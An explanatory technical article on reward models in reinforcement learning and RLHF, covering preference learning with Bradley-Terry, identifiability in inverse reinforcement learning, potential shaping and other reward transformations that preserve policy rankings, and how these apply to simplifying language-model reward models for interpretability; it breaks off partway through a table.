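# Simplifying a Learned Reward Model While Keeping It Equivalent

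## What a reward model is and why it can be rewritten

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the program until its scores go up. The reward function is the rule that produces the score. For chess, a programmer can write this rule in one line that gives 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Nobody can write such a line for considerate driving or a helpful answer, so engineers fit a function, usually a neural network, to human judgements of behaviour. This fitted function is called a reward model. It can score any behaviour, but it has millions or billions of parameters, and reading them reveals almost nothing about why one behaviour scores higher than another.

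A reward model that is hard to read can sometimes be rewritten as one that is much easier to read, because many reward functions reward the same behaviour. Simplifying a reward model while keeping it equivalent means finding one of these easier versions.

### A driver on the way to the airport

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. For example, a driver heading for the airport is at each moment in some *state* (this intersection, this much traffic) and chooses an *action* (left, right, straight on). The driver then makes a *transition* to a new state, which depends partly on chance because a road may turn out to be closed. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to each transition from state $s$ through action $a$ to next state $s'$, and a discount factor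 $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) also includes a probability distribution over starting states in the definition.

The *return* of a journey is the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Suppose the reward is 1 for the transition that reaches the airport and 0 for every other transition, with $\gamma = 0.9$. A route of three transitions has a return of $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and a route of five has a return of $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. The shorter route has the higher return, even though the reward has no term for distance.

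A *policy* is the driver's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each action in each state. Because roads close at random, policies should be compared by their expected return, and a policy with the highest expected return is optimal. A reward function therefore ranks all policies. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the two returns to 8.1 and about 6.6 but leaves the ranking of policies the same.

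### One score for a whole response

This setup is much simpler for language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, treats each exchange as a decision process with a single step. The language model, now the policy, responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the pair, and the episode ends. There is no later reward to discount, so the reward model contributes one number, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$. Training also subtracts a penalty when the policy drifts from the model it started as.

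The InstructGPT team built its reward model from a language model with 6 billion parameters. They removed the last layer, which turns internal activity into predictions of the next word, and trained the rest to output a single number. This method is still used. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which engineers use only the output at the response's final token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and discard those at earlier tokens.

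Reward models are now only one part of the training that follows a language model's pretraining. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists instruction fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Learned rewards are used mainly in preference fine-tuning, which he says largely concerns style and preferences that are hard to quantify. This makes reward models hard to audit, because these tasks have no answer key.

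### Learning a reward from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. In some domains, people found comparing clips easier than scoring them. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach behaviours, such as a backflip, for which the team did not know how to write a reward by hand.

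To turn choices into numbers, the method relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two responses to the same prompt it gives the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

For clips, the sum of the rewards over the clip replaces $r(x,y)$. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) still gives the same formula and loss. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points predicts who wins. They also assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random,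 because people still make mistakes when the difference in reward is very large.

If a reward model gives two responses scores of 3 and 2, the predicted chance that people choose the first is 73%. Scores of 103 and 102 also give 73%, while scores of 6 and 4 give 88%. People's comparisons therefore determine the differences between scores but not their overall level.

Practitioners work around this. Christiano and colleagues normalized their rewards to an average of zero because the data left the position "underdetermined". *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) reports differences in reward for the same reason, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a reward's absolute value has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning. The InstructGPT team shifted its reward model so that human-written demonstrations scored zero on average.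 This fixes one constant for the whole model, but every comparison in the data is between two responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt would not change the loss.

Unlike free constants, errors in a reward model can do harm, and there can be many of them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the people who labelled the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some groups of labellers predicted those groups' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of a group left out of training with 69.6%. Rewriting a reward model while preserving what it rewards also preserves its mistakes, but will hopefully make them easier to see.

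### Learning a reward from demonstrations

When the data are demonstrations of the task, inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains the demonstrated behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the observed one.

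*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows why this problem can be harmless. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, say kilometres driven and hard stops, with unknown weights $\theta$. The expected return is then the same weighted sum of the expected (discounted) feature totals. If a learner's policy produces the same totals as the demonstrator's, it earns the same return under *any* weights, including the true ones, so the learner can match the demonstrator without knowing the weights. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses this property in an algorithm whose policy comes close to the demonstrator's performance, even though the algorithm may never recover the demonstrator's reward.

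Much current work chooses among the candidates by adding a model of how people err. In this model, the demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus for randomness (entropy), and so picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$. Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total return after that action, including the bonus, and a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable demonstrator. The model closely resembles Bradley-Terry, and adding the same number to $Q$ for every action available in a state likewise leaves the probabilities unchanged.

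Skalse and colleagues point out that if two rewards induce exactly the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) likewise note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

Only some of this ambiguity is safe to ignore. Gleave and Toyer separate differences that never change the optimal policy, such as the scale of the reward, from differences that do change it, though perhaps only in states that no demonstrator visited. If every recorded driver took the motorway, two candidate rewards may give motorways similar values and ferries very different ones. We can't tell from the recordings which ferry values are right, so a simplification that removes this difference picks an answer without evidence.

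### Why read a reward before training on it

*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) gives several reasons not to rely on the obvious test of a reward model, which is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. Training can take a lot of computation in a complex environment, which makes it slow to compare several candidate rewards. When the policy turns out badly, the fault may lie in the reward or in the training, and the policy's behaviour alone doesn't show which. Engineers who want to reuse the reward under new conditions would also have to train and test a policy under each of them.

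EPIC measures the distance between two reward functions without training a policy. On a benchmark with a known true reward, it can directly measure how far a learned reward is from the true one. But people learn rewards when they cannot write the true one down. Without the true reward, a distance can show that two learned rewards differ, but not that either is right.

The remaining option is to read the reward model. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) describes a system that learns to drive by watching people. A brake indicator lights up on the dashboard whenever the human brakes, and the system learns to reward braking when the indicator is on. The indicator accompanies the reason for braking but isn't the reason itself, so a policy trained on this reward would probably be unsafe. Someone who could read the reward might catch its dependence on the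 indicator before the system drove a car.

Michaud and colleagues also argue that rewards should be easier to read than policies. They borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which a passenger being driven to the airport by a friend cannot predict any of the turns but can predict where the car will end up. The argument is plausible for objectives but weaker for reward *models*, because a network of 6 billion parameters can represent a simple objective in a complicated way. They claim only that human objectives should grow in complexity more slowly than increasingly capable agents do, not that those objectives are simple. They still want people to inspect policies, since imperfect training can introduce failures that are not in the reward.

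### Removing the surplus

A reward function contains more information than the behaviour depends on, and a reader can remove the excess. Suppose someone pays the airport driver a bonus for progress at every intersection and takes it back for every detour, in amounts that cancel over the journey. This is called potential shaping. The best route stays the same, but the reward now has a number at every intersection, and a reader will be tempted to explain each one. Michaud and colleagues encountered this problem when they applied saliency methods, which highlight the inputs that a network's output is sensitive to. Some of the changes in reward that they found had no effect on how well a trained policy did. Jenner and Gleave therefore propose simplifying the reward model before trying to interpret it. Their procedure only requires computing the reward on chosen inputs, so it works with any network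 design.

Two rewards are equivalent with respect to some object if computing that object from either one gives the same result. The user has to choose the object, which might be the set of optimal policies in one city or the ranking of all policies in any city. Preserving only the optimal policies in one city is a looser requirement, so it leaves more room to simplify. But Skalse and colleagues warn that practical training often falls short of the optimal policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking.

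What counts as simple depends on taste and on how one plans to look at the result. A reward that is zero almost everywhere is easy to read because only a few transitions need attention. Rewards that change smoothly over time or take only two values are also easy to read. Jenner and Gleave treat each of these properties as sufficient but not necessary for readability, and suggest producing several simplified versions for the user to choose from.

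Simplifying a reward model also requires choosing the inputs on which it should be simple. In a small grid world, Jenner and Gleave could include every possible transition. A simulated car on a hill has infinitely many, so they used a sample, drawn the same way as the transitions they meant to plot. The choice of sample matters even more for a language reward model, which accepts any text.

### Rewriting, dropping and imitating

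"Simplifying" can mean any of three operations, which have very different guarantees. Suppose a driving reward is 1 for arriving, minus 0.1 for each hard stop, plus the progress bonus that cancels out.

*Exact rewriting* removes the progress bonus and provably leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

*Deliberate dropping of distinctions* also deletes the penalty for hard stops. This shortens the reward further but changes what it favors, so a driver who brakes violently and arrives a moment sooner can now rank above a smooth one. That may be acceptable to someone who only cares about catching the plane, but the choice depends on what matters to them, which a theorem about equivalence can't determine.

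*Approximate imitation* leaves the reward model unchanged and fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, to its outputs. Russell and Santos did this in 2019 with decision trees, which reach a number through a series of yes-or-no questions. The measure of success is fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate reproduces the original's scores or choices on a stated set of inputs. Jenner and Gleave stress that such a surrogate will usually not be equivalent to the reward it imitates, and Michaud and colleagues worry that it may miss the failure an auditor is looking for. For example, a tree that matches the reward on a thousand ordinary drives may have no branch for a burned-out brake indicator.

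## Deciding which rewards count as equivalent in sequential tasks

An exact rewrite needs a list of changes that provably preserve the chosen object. The simplest is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studied potential shaping, a much more flexible change. The airport driver's progress bonus was an example of potential shaping.

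### Why shaping cancels

Pick any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential. The shaped reward is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

On every transition the agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. To find the effect on a return, discount each added term by its step and sum. Over three steps the added terms are

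$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \big[\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big].$$

The potentials of $s_1$ and $s_2$ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel, leaving $\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$. After $n$ steps the sum is $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. The potential is bounded because there are finitely many states, and $\gamma^n$ shrinks to zero because $\gamma$ is below 1, so over an infinite trajectory the return changes by exactly $-\Phi(s_0)$.

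The policy does not affect the starting state, so shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state. The ranking of policies therefore does not change. The argument does not depend on the transition probabilities, so it holds in any environment with the same states and the same $\gamma$.

A small example shows how different two equivalent rewards can look. An agent starts at A and wants to get to G, where the episode ends. It can wait at A, move between A and B, wait at B, or move from B to G, and every move succeeds. The reward is 1 for moving from B to G and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Set $\Phi(A) = 0.9$, $\Phi(B) = 1$ and $\Phi(G) = 0$:

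| Transition | Original reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0.81 − 0.9 | −0.09 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 | 0 |
| B to B | 0 | 0.9 − 1 | −0.1 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.81 − 1 | −0.19 |
| B to G | 1 | 0 − 1 | 0 |

The direct route A-B-G had a return of 0.9 and now has 0. The route A-A-B-G, which wastes a step, had 0.81 and now has −0.09. Both fell by 0.9, the potential of A, so the direct route is still ahead by 0.09.

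The shaped reward penalizes mistakes instead of rewarding arrival at the goal, as the original does. In this example, each state's potential is the highest return available from that state, so the size of each negative reward is the amount of return the agent gives up by making that move. Both versions are easy to read, but someone who saw only the shaped reward might conclude that reaching G is worth nothing.

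### The potential of a terminal state

When an episode stops after $n$ steps, the leftover term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ does not have time to shrink toward zero. If the final state has a nonzero potential, this term depends on when the agent arrives, and the cancellation fails. If $\Phi(G)$ were −10 in the example, the reward for moving from B to G would become −9. The direct route would then have a return of −8.1, and the route with a wasted step would have a return of −7.38. The slower route would rank above the direct one, and never arriving would rank above both.

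The definition of shaping therefore requires the potential to be zero at terminal states. Skalse and colleagues model a terminal state as one that loops back to itself forever with a reward of 0. Shaping would add $(\gamma - 1)\Phi(G)$ to the reward for each loop, so that reward stays at 0 only if $\Phi(G)$ is zero.

Added rewards that don't come from a potential can badly distort an agent's behavior. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in hand-designed bonuses to this cause. In the example, suppose the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every move from A to B, with no penalty for moving back. The direct route now has a return of 1.9. An agent that moves back and forth between A and B forever gets the bonus on every other step, for a return of $1/(1 - 0.81) \approx 5.3$, and never goes to G. A potential prevents this because returning to A subtracts what moving to B added.

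*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also contains a converse. Apart from positive scaling, potential shaping is the only change to the reward that is safe without further assumptions about the environment. Any other change may make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. Someone who knows the environment can allow more changes.

### Changes that depend on the environment

Suppose the airport driver reaches a river and can take a bridge or a tunnel. The bridge gets the driver across nine times in ten, and otherwise the car ends up in a queue. If the reward is 1 for crossing and 0 for the queue, choosing the bridge earns 0.9 on average. A reward of 0 for crossing and 9 for the queue also averages 0.9. As long as the odds stay the same, every policy earns the same average reward under both.

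This is *S'-redistribution*. If $\tau(s,a)$ is the probability distribution of the next state, a reward $R_2$ is an S'-redistribution of $R_1$ when, for every state and action,

$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,S')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R_1(s,a,S')\big].$$

Transitions that never happen have probability zero in this average, so their rewards can be anything. In the example with A, B and G, the agent can't jump straight from A to G, so a reward of 50 for doing so would change nothing. Skalse and colleagues call the freedom to change the rewards of a chosen set of transitions a *mask*. They distinguish *impossible* transitions, where the next state never follows from that state and action, from *unreachable* ones, which are not part of any possible journey from a starting state.

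The loosest class preserves only the optimal policies. $R_2$ is an *optimality-preserving transformation* of $R_1$ if some function $\Psi$ of states satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under $R_1$. $\Psi$ plays the part of a new table of best achievable returns. The author of the new reward can choose this table freely and then set the rewards so that the actions that were optimal before reach the bound while all others fall short. *How far* they fall short is up to the author.

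For example, if $\Psi$ is zero everywhere in the A-B-G world, any reward that gives 0 to the two correct moves and a negative number to the others qualifies. One such reward gives −1 for waiting at A or going back to it, and −0.1 for waiting at B. The best policy is still to go straight to G, but the ranking of flawed policies can change. Suppose one policy waits at A half the time and never waits at B, while another never waits at A but waits at B nine times in ten. Their expected returns are about 0.82 and 0.47 under the original reward, but about −0.91 and −0.43 under the new one, so the second policy goes from worse to better.

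### What each object reveals about the reward

Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which changes to the reward leave each of a long list of objects the same. The table below gives a selection. The row on the ranking of policies comes from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022). A "fragment" is a finite piece of a trajectory that can start anywhere. "Noisy" comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a known noise level.

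| Object | Changes to the reward that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Mask of impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state; mask of unreachable transitions |
| Q-function of a policy | S'-redistribution |
| Boltzmann policy | S'-redistribution; potential shaping |
| Ranking of all policies | S'-redistribution; potential shaping; positive scaling |
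| Set of optimal policies | Optimality-preserving transformations, which include the three changes in the row above |

If the object is the data used to learn the reward, the table's right-hand column lists the changes to the reward that no amount of that data would reveal. If the object is something to be computed from the reward, the column lists the changes that a simplifier may make. A data source is good enough for a purpose when none of the changes it leaves hidden matter for that purpose.

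The Q-function row follows from the equation that defines $Q$, in which the expected return after an action equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected return from the next state. Rearranging this equation gives the expected immediate reward for each state and action in terms of $Q$, but not how that reward is divided among next states. $Q$ therefore determines the reward only up to S'-redistribution.

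Shaping changes $Q$ by subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from the value of every action in state $s$. A Boltzmann policy, which is the earlier model of a fallible demonstrator without the entropy bonus, is unaffected by any shift in $Q$ that all actions in a state share, so shaping leaves it unchanged. Positive scaling does change the policy, because doubling the rewards makes the demonstrator more decisive. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result with the bonus included.

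Recorded demonstrations are consistent with more reward functions than the policy behind them is. A Boltzmann demonstrator eventually tries every action, so only unreachable transitions go unseen. An optimal demonstrator may avoid large parts of the world, as the drivers who all took the motorway avoided the ferry. The rewards aboard the ferry can then take almost any value, but if a candidate reward makes the crossing very attractive, it must include a large enough penalty for boarding that taking the ferry doesn't become optimal.

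### When two rewards rank all policies alike

Skalse and Abate's theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where every state is reachable. In these environments, two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if potential shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution, applied in any order, can turn one into the other.

It is easy to show that shaping, scaling and S'-redistribution preserve the ranking of policies. Shaping subtracts the same number from every policy's expected return, scaling multiplies every expected return by the same positive number, and S'-redistribution leaves expected returns unchanged. The converse is more surprising: any change to the reward that preserves the ranking must be a combination of these three.

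Suppose $R_1$ and $R_2$ rank all policies the same way, and let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under each. If an agent flips a coin at the start to choose between two policies, its expected return is the average of theirs, and some single policy has that same expected return. Expected return therefore behaves like expected utility over lotteries, where two utility functions that give the same ranking can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. So $J_2(\pi) = c\,J_1(\pi) + d$ for every policy, with $c$ positive.

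Now look at the difference $F = R_2 - c\,R_1$. Every policy has the same expected return $d$ under $F$, so every policy is optimal for it. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) includes a proof that this happens exactly when, in each reachable state, all actions have the same value under $F$. Call this value $V(s)$. For every action it equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which gives

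$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(s,a,S')\big] = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(S')\big].$$

If we set $\Phi = -V$, the right-hand side becomes the expected value of a shaping term. $F$ can differ from that term only in how it divides reward between next states, which is S'-redistribution.

The same result in *Calculus on MDPs* shows that if adding a fixed term $F$ to *every* possible reward never changes the optimal policies, it never changes the ranking of policies either. The extra freedom in optimality-preserving transformations therefore comes from tailoring the change to one particular reward, and using it requires knowing which actions are optimal under that reward.

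Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this extra freedom exists in every environment larger than one state with two actions. In each such environment, some pairs of rewards have the same optimal policies but rank policies differently.

The ranking theorem implies that, with unlimited data, a reward learned from a Boltzmann demonstrator ranks policies as the true reward does, because whatever the demonstrator leaves undetermined does not affect the ranking. An error in the assumed $\beta$ does not change the ranking either, because it only rescales the learned reward. But Skalse and Abate prove that this is the *only* error in the Boltzmann model that is guaranteed to preserve the ranking. Real people are at best roughly Boltzmann, so the guarantee applies only to an idealised demonstrator.

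### Shaping in a reward learned from comparisons

By the table's first row, noisy comparisons of fragments leave no room for shaping. To see why, imagine asking a person to compare a single transition with a fragment of length zero, in which nothing happens and the return is 0. If $p$ is the probability that the person prefers the transition, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

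With unlimited data, $p$ is known exactly, and so is the reward of every possible transition. Shaping would change $p$. In the A-B-G example with $\beta = 1$, the original reward predicts that the move from B to G is chosen over the move from A to B 73% of the time. After shaping, both moves have a reward of 0, so the prediction is 50%.

If a reward model learned from fragment comparisons contains shaping, either the labels contain it or the fit is wrong, because the comparisons don't leave shaping undetermined. The labels are a plausible source. Jenner and Gleave note that people already reward incremental progress, so a person may prefer a clip of the agent moving from A to B over a clip of it waiting at A, even though the agent earns no reward in either. The fit could be wrong because there were too few comparisons, training was poor, or the person's mistakes don't follow the assumed formula.

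Removing the shaping is still legitimate if the goal is to rank policies. But the simplified reward will no longer predict the labels, so checking the model against its training comparisons requires the original reward.

The theorem also depends on idealised data that allows fragments of any length, including zero, whereas Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips. When both clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every reward raises both sums equally, so comparing the clips can't reveal the change. This is harmless in a task that never ends, where adding a constant is the same as shaping with a constant potential, but it can change which behaviour is best in a task that ends. Adding 0.2 to every move in the A-B-G world gives the direct route a return of 1.28, the route with a wasted step 1.35, and waiting at A forever 2. Comparisons of equal-length clips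 would fit the original and altered rewards equally well, although the best behaviour is to go to G under the original and to stay at A under the altered one. Skalse and colleagues leave the general case of restricted clip lengths to future work.

Noise makes comparisons more informative. A person who never made mistakes would always choose the clip with the higher return, even if the difference were tiny. Their choices would show the order of the returns but not the size of the gaps, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one action gives a certain reward of 2, and another gives 3 or nothing with equal odds. The first is better on average, 2 against 1.5. If the 3 were a 10, the gamble would be better, yet the order of the three rewards would be the same. If a person errs more often when returns are close, their error rate shows the size of the gap. This works only if the errors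 follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise would not carry this information.

### When the environment changes

Suppose that roadworks in the bridge example now send the car into the queue half the time, while the tunnel always works and gives a reward of 0.7. Under the original reward, 1 for crossing and 0 for the queue, the bridge is now worth 0.5, so the driver should switch to the tunnel. Under the redistributed reward, 0 for crossing and 9 for the queue, the bridge is worth 4.5, so the driver should stay with the bridge, even though the two rewards agreed on every policy before the roadworks.

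The bridge's value under the new odds can be arbitrarily low. Let $x$ be the reward for crossing and $y$ the reward for the queue. Equivalence under the old odds requires $0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9$. For the bridge to be worth $L$ under the new odds, we also need $0.5x + 0.5y = L$. These equations have a solution for any $L$. For example, if $L = -100$, then $x = 26.125$ and $y = -226.125$.

Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. Wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, some S'-redistribution of the original reward can give each affected state and action any expected reward. Rewriting a reward this way can therefore change which behavior is optimal under the new dynamics. An engineer who learns a reward in a simulator and uses it on a real robot faces this problem, since no simulator matches the real transition probabilities exactly.

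The theorem still applies when the odds change only slightly, but the rewards must be larger to cause the same harm. If the chance of a queue rises only from 10% to 11%, making the bridge worth −100 takes a reward of about 1,010 for crossing and −9,080 for the queue. Limiting the size of the rewards would therefore limit the harm from a small change, but the theorem sets no such limit. It describes what could happen in the worst case and doesn't show that a typical learned reward behaves this way.

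A learned reward may contain S'-redistribution even before it is simplified, because demonstrations from one environment, whether optimal or Boltzmann, cannot reveal it. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments, since a redistribution that cancels out under one set of transition probabilities will usually show up under another.

Another remedy is to let the reward depend only on the state and action. This rules out S'-redistribution, because the reward can no longer vary with the next state. But it assumes that the true reward doesn't depend on the next state either. In the bridge example it does, so a reward restricted in this way would have to assign 0.9 to the bridge. It would still assign 0.9 after the roadworks, when the correct figure is 0.5.

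Potential shaping keeps rewards equivalent under any transition probabilities, but the equivalence can fail when the discount factor changes. Take the A-B-G world again with $\Phi(B) = -10$ and zero potential elsewhere. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the shaped reward is $-9$ for moving from A to B and $11$ for moving from B to G, so the direct route has a return of $-9 + 9.9 = 0.9$, just as before. If the shaped rewards stay the same but $\gamma$ falls to $0.8$, the return is $-9 + 8.8 = -0.2$, and the agent does better by waiting at A for a return of 0. Under the original reward, it would still go to G. Skalse and Abate prove that a learning method that cannot distinguish between rewards that differ by potential shaping cannot guarantee even the right optimal policies under a different discount factor, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

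### Choosing a class

The larger the class of rewards that count as equivalent, the simpler the simplest member can be, and the narrower the use for which it is valid. The choice should start from where the reward will be used:

| Intended use | Changes that are safe |
|---|---|
| Predicting people's comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions only |
| Ranking policies in environments with other dynamics but the same discount | Potential shaping and positive scaling |
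| Ranking policies in one fixed environment | The same, plus S'-redistribution |
| Finding an optimal policy in one fixed environment | Any optimality-preserving transformation |

Jenner and Gleave chose potential shaping for their experiments because they wanted the simplified reward to stay valid under other dynamics. They left out scaling only because their plots could handle rewards of any size. They acknowledge that a larger class might remove more of the noise from a learned reward, at the risk of changing the optimal policy in some other environment. All these guarantees concern how good each policy is under the reward, not how quickly a training algorithm will find a good one.

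When in doubt, the smaller class is usually the better choice, and transfer isn't the only reason. The largest class always contains a reward that gives 0 to every optimal action and −1 to every other. Its form is very simple, but writing it down requires solving the whole task first, and it is really just the optimal policy in the form of a reward. In the A-B-G world, a reader could learn from it to move to B and then to G, but not that reaching G was the goal.

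## Deciding which rewards count as equivalent for language models

Scoring a whole response as a single action, with the prompt as the state, removes most of the freedom that sequential tasks allow. Every response leads to the same terminal state, so no reward can be redistributed between next states. Potential shaping reduces to subtracting $\Phi(x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, because the terminal state has a potential of zero. $\Phi$ can be any function, so shaping can shift all the scores for a prompt by the same amount, and that amount can be anything and can differ between prompts. This *prompt shift* is the main surplus in a language reward model.

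### What comparisons cannot reveal

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the prompt shift into a definition. They call two rewards $r$ and $r'$ equivalent if

$$r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$$

for some function $f$ of the prompt alone. They prove that equivalent rewards predict the same human preferences, and that they have the same optimal policy when training penalises drift from the original model.

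A prompt shift doesn't change the predicted preferences or the training loss, because $f(x)$ cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of reward models that select training data, adds that the shift also doesn't change the ranking of responses within a prompt or the pairwise accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. A benchmark built from such pairs therefore can't detect a prompt shift.

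The converse also holds. Bradley-Terry probabilities determine the difference between any two scores for the same prompt, so two rewards that give the same probability for every pair of responses can differ only by a constant for each prompt. In sequential tasks, comparisons of whole trajectories left less freedom because a person could compare trajectories with different starting states. With language models, both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the comparisons don't determine how one prompt's scores relate to another's.

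Comparisons determine the scale of the scores only because the Bradley-Terry model assumes a fixed amount of noise in people's choices. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a model in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that gives each response an average reward and its own noise level, so it can represent disagreement between people. Suppose two responses have average rewards of 2 and 1, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. People then prefer the first 76% of the time. Averages of 4 and 2 with a standard deviation of 2 also give 76%, so comparisons don't determine the scale in this model.

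Fang and colleagues fix this with two extra labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. With thresholds of 0 and 1, the response with average 2 and standard deviation 1 exceeds the low threshold 97.7% of the time and the high one 84.1% of the time. Doubling leaves the first figure unchanged but raises the second to 93.3%, so the labels reveal the change. Fang and colleagues prove that two thresholds are always enough to determine both the average and the noise. Because the thresholds are the same for every prompt, the labels would also reveal a prompt shift. But the researchers took the labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the level of each prompt's scores is only as reliable as those models.

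### Rewards for unfinished responses

Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, extend the definition to rewards that score a response token by token. Write $y_{\le i}$ for the first $i$ tokens and $y_{<i}$ for the tokens before the $i$-th. They count two such rewards as equivalent if

$$r'(x, y_{\le i}) = r^*(x, y_{\le i}) + f(x, y_{<i}).$$

The shift can now depend on the prompt and everything the model has written so far, but not on the token it is about to choose. If the whole response counts as one unit, only the prompt comes before it, so the shift becomes the ordinary prompt shift.

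This larger class preserves the probability of each next token. In Oi and colleagues' model, that probability is proportional to the original model's probability for the token times $e^{r^*/\beta}$. Adding the same number to $r^*$ for every candidate token therefore doesn't change the probabilities, as in a Boltzmann policy.

Adding the same amount to the reward of every possible next token doesn't change their relative probabilities, but it can change how responses compare on total reward. Suppose every response consists of two tokens, each A or B, and every reward is 0. Now add 3 to the reward of both tokens when they follow an A. After an A, both tokens are still equally likely, but AA and AB now have a total reward of 3, while BA and BB still have 0. If the original model picks all four responses equally often, a policy optimised for total reward at $\beta = 1$ will begin with A 95% of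 the time instead of 50%. When responses are compared position by position, as Oi and colleagues do, the predicted preference for AA over BA at the second position also rises from 50% to 95%.

Unlike the shift in potential shaping, the shift in this larger class has no balancing term that cancels it over the whole response, so it is unsafe when the rewards are summed to score the whole response. It is safe when the reward is used only to choose among next tokens. The training loss that Oi and colleagues built on this definition beat DPO, the method from *Direct Preference Optimization*, on two sets of mathematics problems with all four language models they tried. This result supports the loss but doesn't show that the rewards in the class are interchangeable.

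### Three scores under three changes

For whole responses, how much else a simplifier may change depends on how the scores will be used. Suppose a reward model scores three responses to one prompt as 2, 1 and 0. The table shows the effect of adding 5 to each score, doubling it, and cubing it. The last column assumes that the original language model, called the reference policy, picks the three responses equally often.

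| Scores | Best of three | Probability that people prefer the top response to the middle one | Group-normalised advantages | KL-regularised optimum at $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | Top response | 0.73 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| 7, 6, 5 (add 5) | Top response | 0.73 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
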